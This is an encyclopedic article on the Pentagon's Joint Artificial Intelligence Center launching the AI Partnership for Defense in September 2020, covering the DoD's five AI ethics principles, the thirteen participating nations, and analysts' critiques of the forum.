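# The founding of the AI Partnership for Defense by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2020

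## The Pentagon's AI office and its five ethical principles, 2018 to February 2020

The AI Partnership for Defense is a recurring forum where defence institutions from the United States and friendly countries discuss the military use of artificial intelligence. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon office for speeding up the military's adoption of AI, launched it with an online meeting on 15 and 16 September 2020 for officials from the United States and twelve other countries.

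The JAIC was then a little over two years old. In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technology experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, had recommended a central, well-funded AI organisation inside the Department of Defense. *JAIC*, a note from the AI governance research group GovAI, traces the office to that recommendation. On 27 June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the memorandum that created the office.

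Dana Deasy, the Department's Chief Information Officer, explained the reasons to a House subcommittee that December. In *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, Deasy (2018) warned that heavy Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages. Research bodies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would keep working on the next wave of technology. The JAIC's more immediate job was to get usable AI to the forces and to build shared data, tools and standards so that each service did not start from nothing. Its model was Project Maven, a programme begun in 2017 that uses AI to pick out objects in images and video. The JAIC's first projects aimed to forecast maintenance on H-60 helicopters, speed up disaster relief and spot intruders on military networks, alongside the imagery work that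 Maven had started.

The office had limited power over the military's AI projects. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) described it as overseeing almost all of the military's AI efforts, with projects under $15 million left to the services and agencies. But Deasy told Congress that the JAIC would only coordinate the projects above that threshold and would not control their execution or funding. The office reported to Deasy, and its director was Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who is not the Shanahan who signed the memorandum.

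By 2020 the JAIC was well funded but still small. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the center's budget as $89 million in fiscal year 2019, $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021. Federal News Network put the staff at 70, with plans to double that by 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) reports $2.5 billion of unclassified Department spending on AI and autonomy in fiscal 2021, so the JAIC's budget was about a ninth of the total.

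### Fifteen months of consultation

The defence authorisation act of August 2018, passed soon after the JAIC was founded, required a senior official to coordinate the Department's AI work and help develop "appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies" for it. That role went to the JAIC's director. The Defense Innovation Board drafted the principles in support of this mandate. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that the Secretary of Defense had asked the Board for them in 2018. That same year, protests by Google's employees led the company to drop out of Project Maven, so the Department had a practical reason to show engineers that it had rules.

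The Defense Innovation Board's study ran for 15 months. Its *AI Principles* lists two public listening sessions at universities, three expert roundtables, almost 200 pages of public comments and advice from more than 100 experts, including human rights lawyers, retired generals and arms control activists. The Board also tested the draft in a classified "red team" session, where participants attack a plan to find its weaknesses, and in a table-top exercise built on realistic policy scenarios. An informal working group that included officials from close partner nations helped gather information. Foreign governments therefore had some part in the principles well before the JAIC had a forum for discussing them.

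The Board presented its text at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019, as CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* reports. The text came with twelve recommendations, several of which would have the JAIC sort the Department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, check how well the Department carried out the principles, and hold a yearly conference on AI safety. On 24 February 2020 Deasy announced that Secretary of Defense Mark Esper had directed him to adopt the five principles.

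### What the Department changed

The adopted text, which appears in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the Board's five headings but changes the wording under each.

| Principle | The Board's proposal, October 2019 | The adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings use "appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Department personnel use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and answer for development, deployment and use |
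| Equitable | Deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | "Relevant personnel" have that understanding, on the same auditable basis |
| Reliable | A well-defined domain of use, with lifelong testing of safety, security and robustness inside it | Well-defined uses, with lifelong testing of safety, security and effectiveness inside them |
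| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and either a human or an automatic mechanism can shut down one that escalates or otherwise misbehaves | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the Department can disengage or deactivate one that misbehaves |

Jack Shanahan attributed most of the differences to lawyers fitting the language to the Department, and said the final version kept "the spirit and intent" of the original. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* identified the off switch as the contentious issue. The Board had debated whether to require that a human always be able to shut a system down, and compromised on "human or automated". The adopted text doesn't specify who or what shuts the system down. The omission matters less because the Board's version would already have allowed a purely automatic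 shutdown. The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* explains that the Board was cautious because the military already owns weapons without AI that nobody can recall after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI might have limited its options.

Two less noticeable deletions probably matter more. The Board wanted people to remain responsible for a system's outcomes as well as its use, but the final text left out outcomes. The Board also asked for tests of robustness, meaning roughly that a system keeps working in unusual conditions or when an enemy tries to fool it. The final text replaced this with effectiveness, a looser term, since a system can be effective on a test range without being robust elsewhere. Another change was an improvement. Shanahan pointed out that "relevant personnel" covers more people than "technical experts" did, so an operator with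 no technical training now has a claim to understand the tool.

### The principles applied to a model that flags targets

Suppose a model scans drone video, draws a box around anything it scores as a likely military vehicle, and sends those frames to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them up the chain of command. This is close to what Project Maven does. The Defense Innovation Board discusses in some detail what each principle would require of such a system.

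Under the *responsible* principle, a person must decide what to do when a model flags an object on a screen. Different named people hold authority over the model's design, its testing and the training of analysts. A commander who acts on a flag answers for that choice under the law of war, even if the model's error led to a strike on the wrong target. To choose properly, she needs to know how often the model errs and in what conditions.

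The Board chose the word *equitable* over "fair" because the Department does not want fair fights. A model that singles out enemy vehicles is biased by design, but unintended bias can come from the training data. For example, if most of the footage of pickup trucks shows fighters driving them, the model may flag farmers. Builders would have to compare false alarms across regions and vehicle types and correct the gaps, and analysts would have to report patterns they notice in the field.

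To make the model *traceable*, builders would record where the footage came from, who labelled it, when, and on what assumptions. The Board suggests using "datasheets", standard forms that accompany a dataset, for this. Logs would show who used the model and for what purpose, so that someone would notice if a tool approved for counting tanks came to be used for tracking people. The analyst also needs some understanding of what a score of 0.8 means. A small drone, however, has little room to store the data that a later review would need.

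The *reliable* principle requires builders to write down what a model is for, such as analyzing daylight footage of desert terrain from a given range of heights, and to test it for that use. An analyst who runs it on footage of a snowy forest is using it outside the conditions it was tested for. Testing must also continue after delivery, because training on new data in effect produces a new model. The Board acknowledged that traditional testing methods are not good enough for systems that keep learning in the field, and that even a "frozen" model, which no longer learns, needs new testing techniques.

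Under *governable*, the model should detect when the images stop resembling its training data, then either halt or hand the question back to a person. Users need to be able to switch it off and continue by eye. The Board also worried about speed, comparing the danger to a stock-market crash in which automated trades feed on one another. Its suggested circuit breakers included separating AI systems from each other and requiring several layers of authorisation. In this example, those measures would prevent a burst of mistaken flags from leading directly to the use of a weapon.

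### Legal standing, and who was to carry it out

The Secretary adopted the principles as department policy, so a later Secretary could rewrite them without a vote in Congress. The Board seems to have seen this weakness, because its first recommendation was that the JAIC propose formal policy documents to make the principles last. The Constitution, Title 10 of the US Code (the statute that governs the armed forces), treaties and the law of war already applied, regardless of the February announcement. If engineers built the target-flagging model into a weapon, the weapon would still need the usual legal review of whether it is indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering.

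The principles cover more than the Department's earlier rule, a 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems. They apply to both combat and non-combat uses of AI, from targeting to promotions and aircraft repair. The directive did not address AI specifically or cover AI outside weapons, so it probably would not have applied to a model that only sends pictures to an analyst.

The Department of Defense named the JAIC as the focal point for coordinating implementation. Jack Shanahan had hired an AI ethicist, and promised guidance on procurement, technical safeguards, risk mitigation and training. These areas touch most stages of an AI system's life, from design and data collection to testing, fielding and upkeep. But the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) counted the adoption of the principles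 among the few steps that the JAIC had taken towards a governance framework by March 2020. The auditors also found that the JAIC still needed a standard definition of AI and a way to account accurately for the Department's AI projects. Without an accurate list of its AI systems, the Department would find it hard to apply the principles to all of them.

### The complaint about vagueness

Within a day, critics objected to the word "appropriate". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told the Associated Press that the word was "open to a lot of interpretations" and that the exercise looked like "a bit of an ethics-washing project" (Inquirer News, *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, 2020). The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objected that the principles put no restrictions on how the military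 may use AI in war and gave no detail on how the Department would reduce bias.

Shanahan answered that the breadth was deliberate, because specific restrictions would go out of date and handcuff the military. "Tech adapts. Tech evolves," he said. The phrase comes from the 2012 directive, which asks that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats had made a fuller version of this argument in 2016, when they defended the phrase at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. They argued that the right amount of judgment depends on what the weapon does, how its operator interacts with it, how close civilians are and how quickly conditions may change, so no single standard could fit every case.

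That is a fair reason for not writing one threshold into a one-page statement, but it does not explain why the Department could not set thresholds for particular kinds of use. The Board's proposal to sort uses by risk would have been a natural starting point. In the same Inquirer News story, Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, called the principles a good first step but said the military still had to show that it could critically evaluate the huge stores of data its AI systems use.

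### Allies and rivals in the February announcement

Crootof also hoped that American adoption would help to establish international norms, and officials had already expressed similar aims. In 2018 Deasy had promised Congress "multilateral cooperation on the safe and ethical use of AI for national security". In February 2020, seven months before the JAIC convened its first meeting with foreign officials, Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the Board, praised the principles as a way to ensure that democracies adopt new technology responsibly.

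Shanahan told reporters that, based on his conversations in Europe, the United States and its allies had "much in common" on the ethical and safe use of military AI. According to Air Force Times, he set this in "stark contrast to Russia and China", whose military use of AI he said raised serious concerns about human rights and international norms. He also saw an advantage for the United States. Lopez (2020), in *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*, reports his view that whichever country put such principles into practice would stay ahead in the technology "for many years". The order of Esper's statement suggests his priorities. He first said that the United States, "together with our allies and partners", had to accelerate the adoption of AI and prevail on future battlefields, and then made the commitment to lawful and responsible behaviour in the next sentence.

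## The first meeting, September 2020

Before it started the multinational partnership, the JAIC worked with countries individually. In June 2019 it held a technology exchange of several days, focused on disaster relief, with Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), a government body that provides technology to the country's armed forces. DSTA (2019) said that rescue work in the Asia-Pacific often involves several countries at once, and that AI could shorten searches and help rescuers decide where to send resources. The agency called the exchange a "first step" and said the two sides had also discussed other uses of AI. Disaster relief was probably an easy place to start, because the JAIC already had a project on it and neither side had to reveal much about its weapons.

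Talks about policy ran alongside this technical work. Mark Beall, the JAIC's head of strategy and policy, had been working on international cooperation since early 2019. In January 2020, after two days of discussions, Jack Shanahan told reporters at NATO headquarters in Brussels that he had found "far more commonalities than there are differences", especially on AI principles, as MeriTalk's *JAIC Director Future of Defense AI Relies on Global Collaboration* reports. He also warned of a "grave danger of over-regulating". Esper adopted the five principles the following month. By September, according to Breaking Defense, the JAIC had been in touch with "40 to 50" friendly nations.

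### Esper's announcement

Esper publicly announced the partnership on 9 September 2020 in *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, a speech to a symposium that the JAIC had organised. He first discussed the five ethical principles for AI, saying that the US military had been the first in the world to adopt such principles and was now teaching people to apply them. A nine-week course trained staff who work on AI systems, from design to upkeep. A six-week pilot course for more than 80 procurement specialists would begin the next month.

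Esper then said that the JAIC would launch a partnership the following week with defence organisations from more than ten nations, "with a focus on incorporating ethical principles into the AI delivery pipeline". Much of the speech concerned competition with China and Russia, but he did not mention either country when he described the partnership.

Deasy spoke at the same symposium a day later. MeriTalk's *JAIC Taking Ethical AI Mission Overseas DoD CIO Says* quotes him saying that the American work on the principles had "gained the attention of our international partners". He thus presented the meeting as a response to foreign interest, whereas Esper, who had talked of "shaping new international norms", presented it as an American attempt to set the rules. Both can be true, and the way the JAIC arrived at its guest list suggests that foreign interest did matter.

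### Who came

Twelve foreign delegations joined the Americans on Microsoft Teams on 15 and 16 September. Official and press accounts usually refer to "13 nations", which includes the United States.

| Relation to the United States in September 2020 | Delegations |
|---|---|
| NATO members | Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France, Norway, United Kingdom |
| Treaty allies outside NATO | Australia, Japan, South Korea |
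| Close partners without a mutual-defence treaty | Finland, Israel, Sweden |

Israel already worked closely with the United States on cyber warfare, intelligence and arms. Finland and Sweden, neutral during the Cold War, had been moving towards NATO for years but had not yet joined. Beall told Breaking Defense that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever brought this group together "under one banner before". About 100 officials took part, some 20 of them American, leaving an average of six or seven for each foreign delegation. Delegations of that size could have included policy staff, lawyers and engineers, but the JAIC did not publish a list of names.

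The JAIC seems to have had no formal test for admission. It called its partners "like-minded", and Beall described the shared values as "digital liberty and human rights" and international humanitarian law. Among such countries, the founding members were those that had responded most keenly to the JAIC's outreach. Beall wanted the forum to be as inclusive as possible and said he would welcome responsible AI from competitors too, but he did not expect China or Russia to join soon.

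Enthusiasm was a criterion, which helps to explain the uneven list of attendees. Only six of America's 29 NATO allies came. Germany and the Netherlands were absent, as was Singapore, which had held an exchange with the JAIC the year before and joined in 2021. The Diplomat's *Pentagon Hosts Meeting on Ethical Use of Military AI With Allies* (2020) pointed out that India was also absent, although Australia and Japan, which belong to the Quad with India and the United States, attended. Attendance is therefore a poor measure of how close a country was to Washington in general. Countries also did not need their own ethical principles to attend, since some of those present were still writing theirs.

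### Two days of talks

The first day covered ethical principles and military uses of AI, and the second covered implementation. The JAIC staff responsible included Beall; Stephanie Culberson, who headed international AI policy; and Alka Patel, who headed the ethics team. The JAIC (2020) reported that representatives shared "lessons learned and best practices", but it did not attribute any to a particular country.

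Implementation was the harder subject, because a ministry has to decide at which stage of the pipeline to check for a principle, what evidence the checker needs and what happens to a system that fails. MeriTalk reports that the Department began writing the principles into its requests for proposals to contractors in May 2020, and that the first class of "Responsible AI Champions" finished its training in July. The American hosts were therefore only a few months ahead of their guests, and probably had little experience of implementation to share on the second day.

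Some of the guests had ideas that the Americans could use. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a comparison of allied policies, describes a method from the French defence ministry's 2019 AI strategy. Engineers analyse the risks while they are still designing a system and grade how critical its function is. The grade determines how safe, secure and explainable the system must be before the ministry will validate it. For the model that flags vehicles in drone footage, engineers would ask at the outset how much harm a wrong flag could do, and would set a tougher standard if the flags feed into strikes than if they only help to sort an archive. The Defense Innovation Board had wanted the JAIC to sort AI uses by risk in a similar way. However, the French strategy offered little on how to validate a system whose behaviour changes after delivery.

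Officials expected to leave lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, to the United Nations. Governments had been discussing them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Diplomats often lead those talks, as Stanley-Lockman notes, whereas defence ministries have more say over the rest of military AI. The Diplomat observed that states had yet to agree even on a definition of the weapons, and a two-day meeting on the question might have made no more progress.

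This division suited the United States better than it suited some of the countries it had invited. The Pentagon already had separate rules for autonomous weapons and for AI, so it could easily treat them as two subjects, while many allies handled both together. France's Defence Ethics Committee, set up in January 2020, began with augmented soldiers and autonomy in weapons, and had not taken up AI tools that only advise a commander. Its main work on machines was therefore in the area that the partnership was leaving to the UN.

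The thirteen countries still had much to discuss, including image analysis, intelligence, maintenance and command software. But The Diplomat doubted how far governments could discuss such technology without breaking their own export-control laws or giving away a military advantage. Starting with ethics postponed that problem. Beall told Breaking Defense that the group was "starting with policy challenges" and that he hoped for technical cooperation later. His "personal goal" was a framework for pooling data and working together on algorithms.

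### What the partners agreed to

The partners issued a joint statement, and The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* quotes its aims, which include to "promote the responsible use of AI" and to "advance shared interests and best practices". A ministry could meet both by attending and taking part. Neither aim sets a deadline, requires a country to change how it buys or tests AI, or assigns anyone to check compliance.

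The JAIC described the partnership as a "recurring forum" for discussing policies, approaches and challenges, and did not mention binding duties, a budget or a secretariat in its account. It convened the first meeting and planned the next for early 2021, aiming for three a year. The forum therefore depended on one American office, at least at the beginning. But a treaty or a permanent organisation would probably have taken years to negotiate, and the JAIC brought twelve governments together less than seven months after the Pentagon adopted its principles.

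The practical promises also became a little weaker between the announcement and the meeting. Esper had said that the partnership would grow over the coming year "as we create new frameworks and tools" for sharing data, developing systems together and improving interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to exchange information and operate together. The JAIC's account repeats most of that sentence but changes the frameworks to "a goal of creating potential frameworks". Culberson was similarly careful. She said, "Together we can commit to the design, development, and use of responsible AI," but did not say that the partners had made that commitment.

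Nearly all public information about the discussion comes from the American organisers, so there is little outside confirmation of their view that it went well. When Britain hosted the fourth meeting in 2021, the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum* explained the forum's purpose in almost the same words as the JAIC's spokesman had used before the first meeting, so it adds little. It indicates that Britain was content with the American description of the forum and thought the forum worth hosting.

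### Whether anyone adopted the five principles

The five principles were the meeting's main topic and leading example. The National Interest writes that the Department convened the countries to "socialize" its principles, which in Washington usage means familiarizing others with an idea in the hope that they will come to support it. That falls well short of adoption, and there is no sign that any of the twelve countries adopted the American text at the meeting.

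Patel gave the fullest account of how the principles came up. Harper (2020), in *U.S. Military Wants to Bring Allies into AI Fold*, an article for National Defense Magazine, reports that Patel considered the meeting a success and found "alignment in terms of the need for democratic values" in how countries design and use AI. But Patel also said that some participants already had their own AI ethics principles and others were drafting theirs, so her question for the group was how to "align on interoperability of principles". Her wording implies that each country will keep its own list, and that the issue is whether the lists are compatible enough for forces to work together.

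Suppose an American model flags a truck and sends the image to a coalition headquarters, where a French officer must decide what to do with it. French policy calls for critical AI applications to be auditable, and the ministry wants records of the data and settings behind them. If the American supplier refuses to release those records, the officer may have to ignore the flag, even though the model meets every American requirement. Both countries endorse traceability, but they may disagree about who is entitled to see the records. Patel's next step was to see whether the partners could agree on "specific tools or processes", and a common form for such records would be one candidate.

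Stanley-Lockman raises a political version of the problem. An ally with advanced technology might send AI support to an operation in place of troops, and countries with soldiers on the ground might conclude that it was avoiding its share of the danger. To resolve this, allies would have to agree on what they owe each other when machines replace some of the people at risk, and agreement on documentation wouldn't settle that.

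Patel said that some participants already had principles, but eleven months after the meeting Stanley-Lockman found that the United States was still the only country to have adopted ethical principles for defence. Patel may have been counting civilian principles or unofficial military documents, and Australia had both. Its government had published eight voluntary AI ethics principles for businesses and public bodies in 2019. The military document was a technical report, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, in which Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) presented the results of a workshop and stated that these did not represent an official position. Devitt and Copeland (2021) confirmed in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that the Australian defence organisation had not adopted its own AI governance framework.

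The Australian Defence Science and Technology Group's report, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, is still useful for judging American influence. It arranges the subject under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Three of these closely match American headings, and the report compares its "trust" with the American "reliable". Law has its own heading, whereas the American list treats it as background to all five principles. Bias, which the Americans cover under "equitable", has no separate heading. The report also supplies a checklist, a risk matrix and a template for a legal and ethical assurance plan, which Australian defence staff were trying out by 2021. Australia was arguably ahead here, because a project manager can fill in a checklist without first having to turn a one-sentence principle into tasks.

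France's 2019 strategy instead used the term "controlled AI", and control included independence from foreign suppliers. It described a "stranglehold on AI exerted by China and the United States". A French delegation could agree with its hosts about human responsibility and good documentation and still regard reliance on American software as a risk in itself, which the five principles do not address.

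Other participants had published less. In 2021 Stanley-Lockman classed the British and Canadian approaches as "emerging" and found no public position from Japan or South Korea. She suggested that several smaller allies might be waiting for a multilateral agreement before spending effort on national rules that they would later have to revise. The partnership could offer them ideas but no agreed text to copy. NATO did produce such a text, its Principles of Responsible Use, which the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) describes as being at the forefront of the alliance's later AI strategy.

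## Why the JAIC wanted the partnership, and how analysts judged it in 2020

American officials emphasized different reasons for creating the partnership. Mark Beall put shared values such as human rights first. Stephanie Culberson also spoke of responsible AI at the time of the meeting, but five months later she gave a more practical account in Defense News' *For US and allies, prepping for AI warfare starts with the data* (2021). In separate talks with friendly countries, she had noticed that they, like the Pentagon, struggled to expand AI projects, train staff and overcome resistance to new technology, and she thought they might as well all work on these problems together. She did not want the partnership "just to be the U.S. projecting". She also found ordinary meetings between militaries rigid, so the partnership used roundtables, short talks and case studies.

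Shared values probably mattered more as a condition of entry than as the partnership's purpose. They help to explain why the JAIC trusted these countries, but common problems gave the countries something to discuss. The values were also less settled than officials implied. Denmark, one of the twelve guests, used its national AI strategy to accuse both the United States and China of investing in AI "with little regard for responsibility, ethical principles and privacy", a passage quoted in *Artificial divide*, Ulrike Franke's paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations.

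Esper cared more about norms. He told the symposium that the five principles reinforced America's role as "the global security partner of choice". According to Defense One's *New Pentagon Initiative Aims to Help Allies, Contractors Work Together on AI* (2020), defence leaders hoped the principles would reassure Silicon Valley and wary European allies about working with the US military. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told the same outlet that shaping global norms with like-minded countries was among the most important things the United States could do. If thirteen militaries follow a rule, they can present it to others as common practice rather than one country's policy.

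Interoperability was the most directly military motive. Culberson feared that each country would build its own systems and discover, "next time we need to go to war together", that none of them could connect. The US Air Force and Army were already planning AI-based networks to link sensors with weapons, and it would be easier to include allies early than to add them later. Before the partnership existed, EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, had warned of a growing digital gap between American and European forces, citing an estimate that Europe would need $30-50 billion a year for a decade to close it. A discussion forum could do little to close that gap, but it could help with the legal and ethical side of interoperability. Culberson argued in a JAIC statement of May 2021 that interoperability also requires "a shared ethical framework".

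Beall's "personal goal" of pooling data and working together on algorithms was the most ambitious. Culberson, who was more cautious, told Defense News that the partners were not developing AI systems together and first had to become "AI-ready", which meant collecting and storing data properly. She doubted that the Americans still had all the data they had gathered in Afghanistan over twenty years. In a few years, she said, the countries might consider building a joint system for combining data. Such a system could, for example, pool sensor readings from machines to predict when parts would fail.

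### What two allies must settle before they share a model

Pooling data on engine parts would be easier than pooling intelligence. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020), published some months before the first meeting, discusses a model that finds surface-to-air missile sites in images. The United States and Norway, for example, might want to build such a model together.

Allies would have to agree on what an AI model was for. Norway might accept one that warns pilots about missile sites but object to one that helps choose targets. Lin-Greenberg suggests that allies begin with narrow, non-combat agreements, such as the American arrangement with Singapore on disaster relief.

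The two governments would then have to decide which images to share. Allies usually share finished intelligence, such as a briefing that gives the location of a missile site but leaves out how analysts found it. A model that recognises such sites must instead be trained on many original images of known sites and other facilities, and these contain technical details that could reveal what a country's satellites can and cannot see. Each side would also want limits on reuse. Lin-Greenberg notes that allies shared intelligence with Turkey for operations against Islamic State, and that Turkey may have used it against Kurdish forces in Syria. The governments might not have the right to share some of the data, because contractors often treat data from the equipment they build as their own property.

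Analysts in both countries would have to label the images the same way. If the Americans label an empty launch site as a missile site and the Norwegians label it as an ordinary clearing, the model trains on contradictory labels. The files also need a common format and a network that both militaries can reach. Both archives need good protection, because an enemy who breaks into the weaker one could "poison" the data with false images and cause errors for both forces. Lin-Greenberg describes an experiment in which academic researchers used this method to make a model mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

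After training, the model would still need a steady supply of new images. The allies would have to decide how far to trust its results, and who could act on them when a mobile launcher might leave before two governments had finished consulting. They could give commanders authority in advance to act within agreed limits, as NATO considered doing for missile defence. But a junior officer might then use force in a way that one of the governments would have refused.

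Cryptography could ease some of the secrecy problem. In secure multiparty computation, several parties feed data into a calculation and receive the result without seeing each other's inputs. The Norwegians could learn where the model had found a possible missile site without receiving the American image. However, the partners would still have to agree on what the model is for, and the method probably makes a partner's labelling mistakes harder to spot.

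Lin-Greenberg therefore recommends formal agreements that spell out each member's duties, and expects the difficulties to be worse in loose coalitions. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, however, Stanley-Lockman (2021) considers the partnership useful because its members did not have to negotiate a formal agreement. That allowed the JAIC to bring in countries such as Japan, South Korea, Finland and Israel, which the existing arrangements for military research covered poorly or left out. The two views are compatible if the partnership's purpose is to compare policies, but its informality is a weakness if members are meant to exchange raw imagery. Stanley-Lockman found that by August 2021 the partnership's discussions had dealt more with policies and processes than with technical measures for exchanging data.

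### Whether the partnership was aimed at China and Russia

"It's not about countering anybody," Beall told Breaking Defense in the week of the meeting, but Esper's speech a week earlier suggests that countering rivals was part of the purpose. Esper began with great-power competition and said the United States could not "cede the high ground to revisionist powers". He then described Russia's use of drones and cyberattacks in Ukraine, Chinese firms' sales of autonomous drones, and China's use of AI to repress Uighurs and identify protesters in Hong Kong. He said the contrast with American leadership "couldn't be clearer" and offered the five principles as evidence. He named no rival when he turned to the partnership, but he had already spent several minutes explaining why international norms mattered.

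Other accounts support this reading. Defense One opened its story by saying that the Pentagon was launching the partnership to compete better with China and Russia. In its own account of the meeting, the JAIC looked forward to a "strong coalition" that could "deter shared threats", and in its May 2021 statement it referred to "an era of great power competition". Megan Lamberth of CNAS told Defense News that the Pentagon would need such partnerships as its competition with China developed.

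Beall still had a point, because the JAIC did not ask members to limit their dealings with China or Russia, and ministries would have needed help with training and data whether or not they had a common rival. He also had good reason to avoid the language of a bloc, since some of the governments that attended would have been harder to persuade to join an openly anti-Chinese forum. Franke's paper for ECFR found little European interest in a front against China, and very few of the 21 national AI strategies that EU members had published or drafted covered geopolitics. France's did, but it warned against becoming "digital colonies" of both Chinese and American companies.

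Beall said he would welcome responsible AI from competitors, which suggests a second reading, that the partnership was open to any country that changed its conduct. But the JAIC never explained what a rival would have to change. A promise to follow similar principles would hardly have been enough. Marijan (2021), in *Charting the way forward*, a report for the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, notes that China already had its "Beijing AI Principles", which closely resembled those of the United States and some allies. Critics doubted the Chinese principles because of how the Chinese state had used AI against minorities.

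Marijan's own objection is that countries rarely accept norms they had no part in writing. Oleg Khramov, a senior Russian security official, had complained that developed countries such as the United States promoted AI rules that benefited themselves. An invitation to join later, on terms the American allies had already settled, would not have addressed his complaint. Marijan also worries that rivals may misjudge what an allies-only group is doing, and cites Paul Scharre's warning that countries that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing.

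The competitive reading fits the evidence from 2020 better, because the JAIC had announced no plan for a discussion beyond the partnership. Beall may well have meant his offer sincerely, but it remained hypothetical. There is still a reasonable case for starting with friendly countries. Marijan herself reports that Russia had been uncooperative in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and a smaller group can start without its consent. She also accepts that norms developed inside the partnership could help a wider discussion later.

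### Legal obstacles and secrecy

Lena Trabucco, then a doctoral candidate at Northwestern University and the University of Copenhagen, wrote the most detailed early critique. In *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction*, she called the partnership "necessary and welcome" but raised three problems: legal interoperability, the absence of some European countries, and the lack of a strategy.

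Legal interoperability means allies can act together while each meets its own legal obligations. Because seven of the twelve guests were European, Trabucco was particularly concerned about European data rules and thought that sharing data might require special agreements. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Responsible AI for defence applications* (2021) raised a similar question about national duties to protect data.

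EU data law was probably a smaller obstacle than Trabucco suggested. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers only personal data, so it would not restrict readings from a helicopter gearbox. It also excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The European Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI, which set out its plans for regulating the technology, did not cover military uses.

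The exemption has limits. A defence ministry's personnel files are not obviously a matter of national security, and companies that collect data for a ministry may have to follow the ordinary rules. In October 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that EU privacy law still applies when a government orders telecoms companies to pass customer data to its security services. National laws can add further restrictions. Drone video that shows identifiable people would therefore need more legal work than pictures of missile sites.

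Trabucco's broader point also applies outside data law. Ten of the twelve guests had joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, but the United States had not. If an American planning tool recommended laying such mines, an officer from one of those ten countries could not lawfully help carry out the recommendation. Stanley-Lockman treats legal interoperability as something the partnership's policy discussions could help create, which would make the differences in law a reason to hold the meetings.

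Export controls posed a more serious problem for Beall's hopes of working together on algorithms. American rules cover technical information about weapons as well as the weapons themselves, so an engineer may need permission to explain a targeting model's design to a foreign officer. The Diplomat also questioned how officials could discuss AI in detail without discussing the drones or underwater vehicles that would carry it. Culberson's early topics, such as data storage and workforce training, largely avoided this problem but also kept the partners away from the most sensitive military uses.

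Countries can work closely together despite secrecy. Stanley-Lockman reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had already shared data for Project Maven. In 2018 the same countries tested software in Australia meant to let one operator control 17 unmanned systems. But these governments had shared secrets for decades, and only three of the JAIC's twelve guests belonged to the alliance. For the wider membership, she expected the sensitivity of data to remain "a core obstacle" to advanced cooperation.

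### Missing Europeans and the question of strategy

Trabucco thought that the absence of Germany and the Netherlands might signal deeper disagreement. France wanted to bring AI into its armed forces, while Germany preferred to stress the technology's economic and social uses. The American hosts would have to find an approach that suited both. German caution reflected public unease. A survey cited by Lin-Greenberg found that 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. But South Korea, where opposition was 74 percent, attended the first meeting, so public opinion alone cannot explain the guest list.

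Both missing countries had joined by August 2021, which suggests that they were slower or more hesitant rather than opposed to the idea. In her paper for ECFR, Franke argued that a forum with only some European members was "not constructive" because it could create new differences between countries that ought to be harmonising their policies. She advised NATO, and possibly the EU and its member states, to join. She also thought NATO was probably the best place for transatlantic work on military AI, given its long experience of getting allied forces to operate together.

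Trabucco argued that the partnership needed a vision "more concrete than just ethical values", though she allowed that a loose plan left room to deal with unexpected problems. She cited Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, who told Defense One after Esper's announcement that China had a clear vision of AI in war and society and was exporting it. He said the United States could not compete "without offering a different and compelling vision" that involved its friends and allies. Singer was addressing American policy as a whole, and a forum of defence officials could not have supplied a vision for AI across society. But its members could have stated which military uses they wanted to develop and which they would refuse.

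It had done neither by early 2021. Culberson planned to spend the next two years laying a solid foundation for AI-readiness and finding a way to assess whether members had reached it. That would give ministries a goal, but a military can be ready to use AI without having decided where it should not. After the partnership had met twice, The Ploughshares Monitor found no clear sign of where the partners would "draw their lines in the sand".

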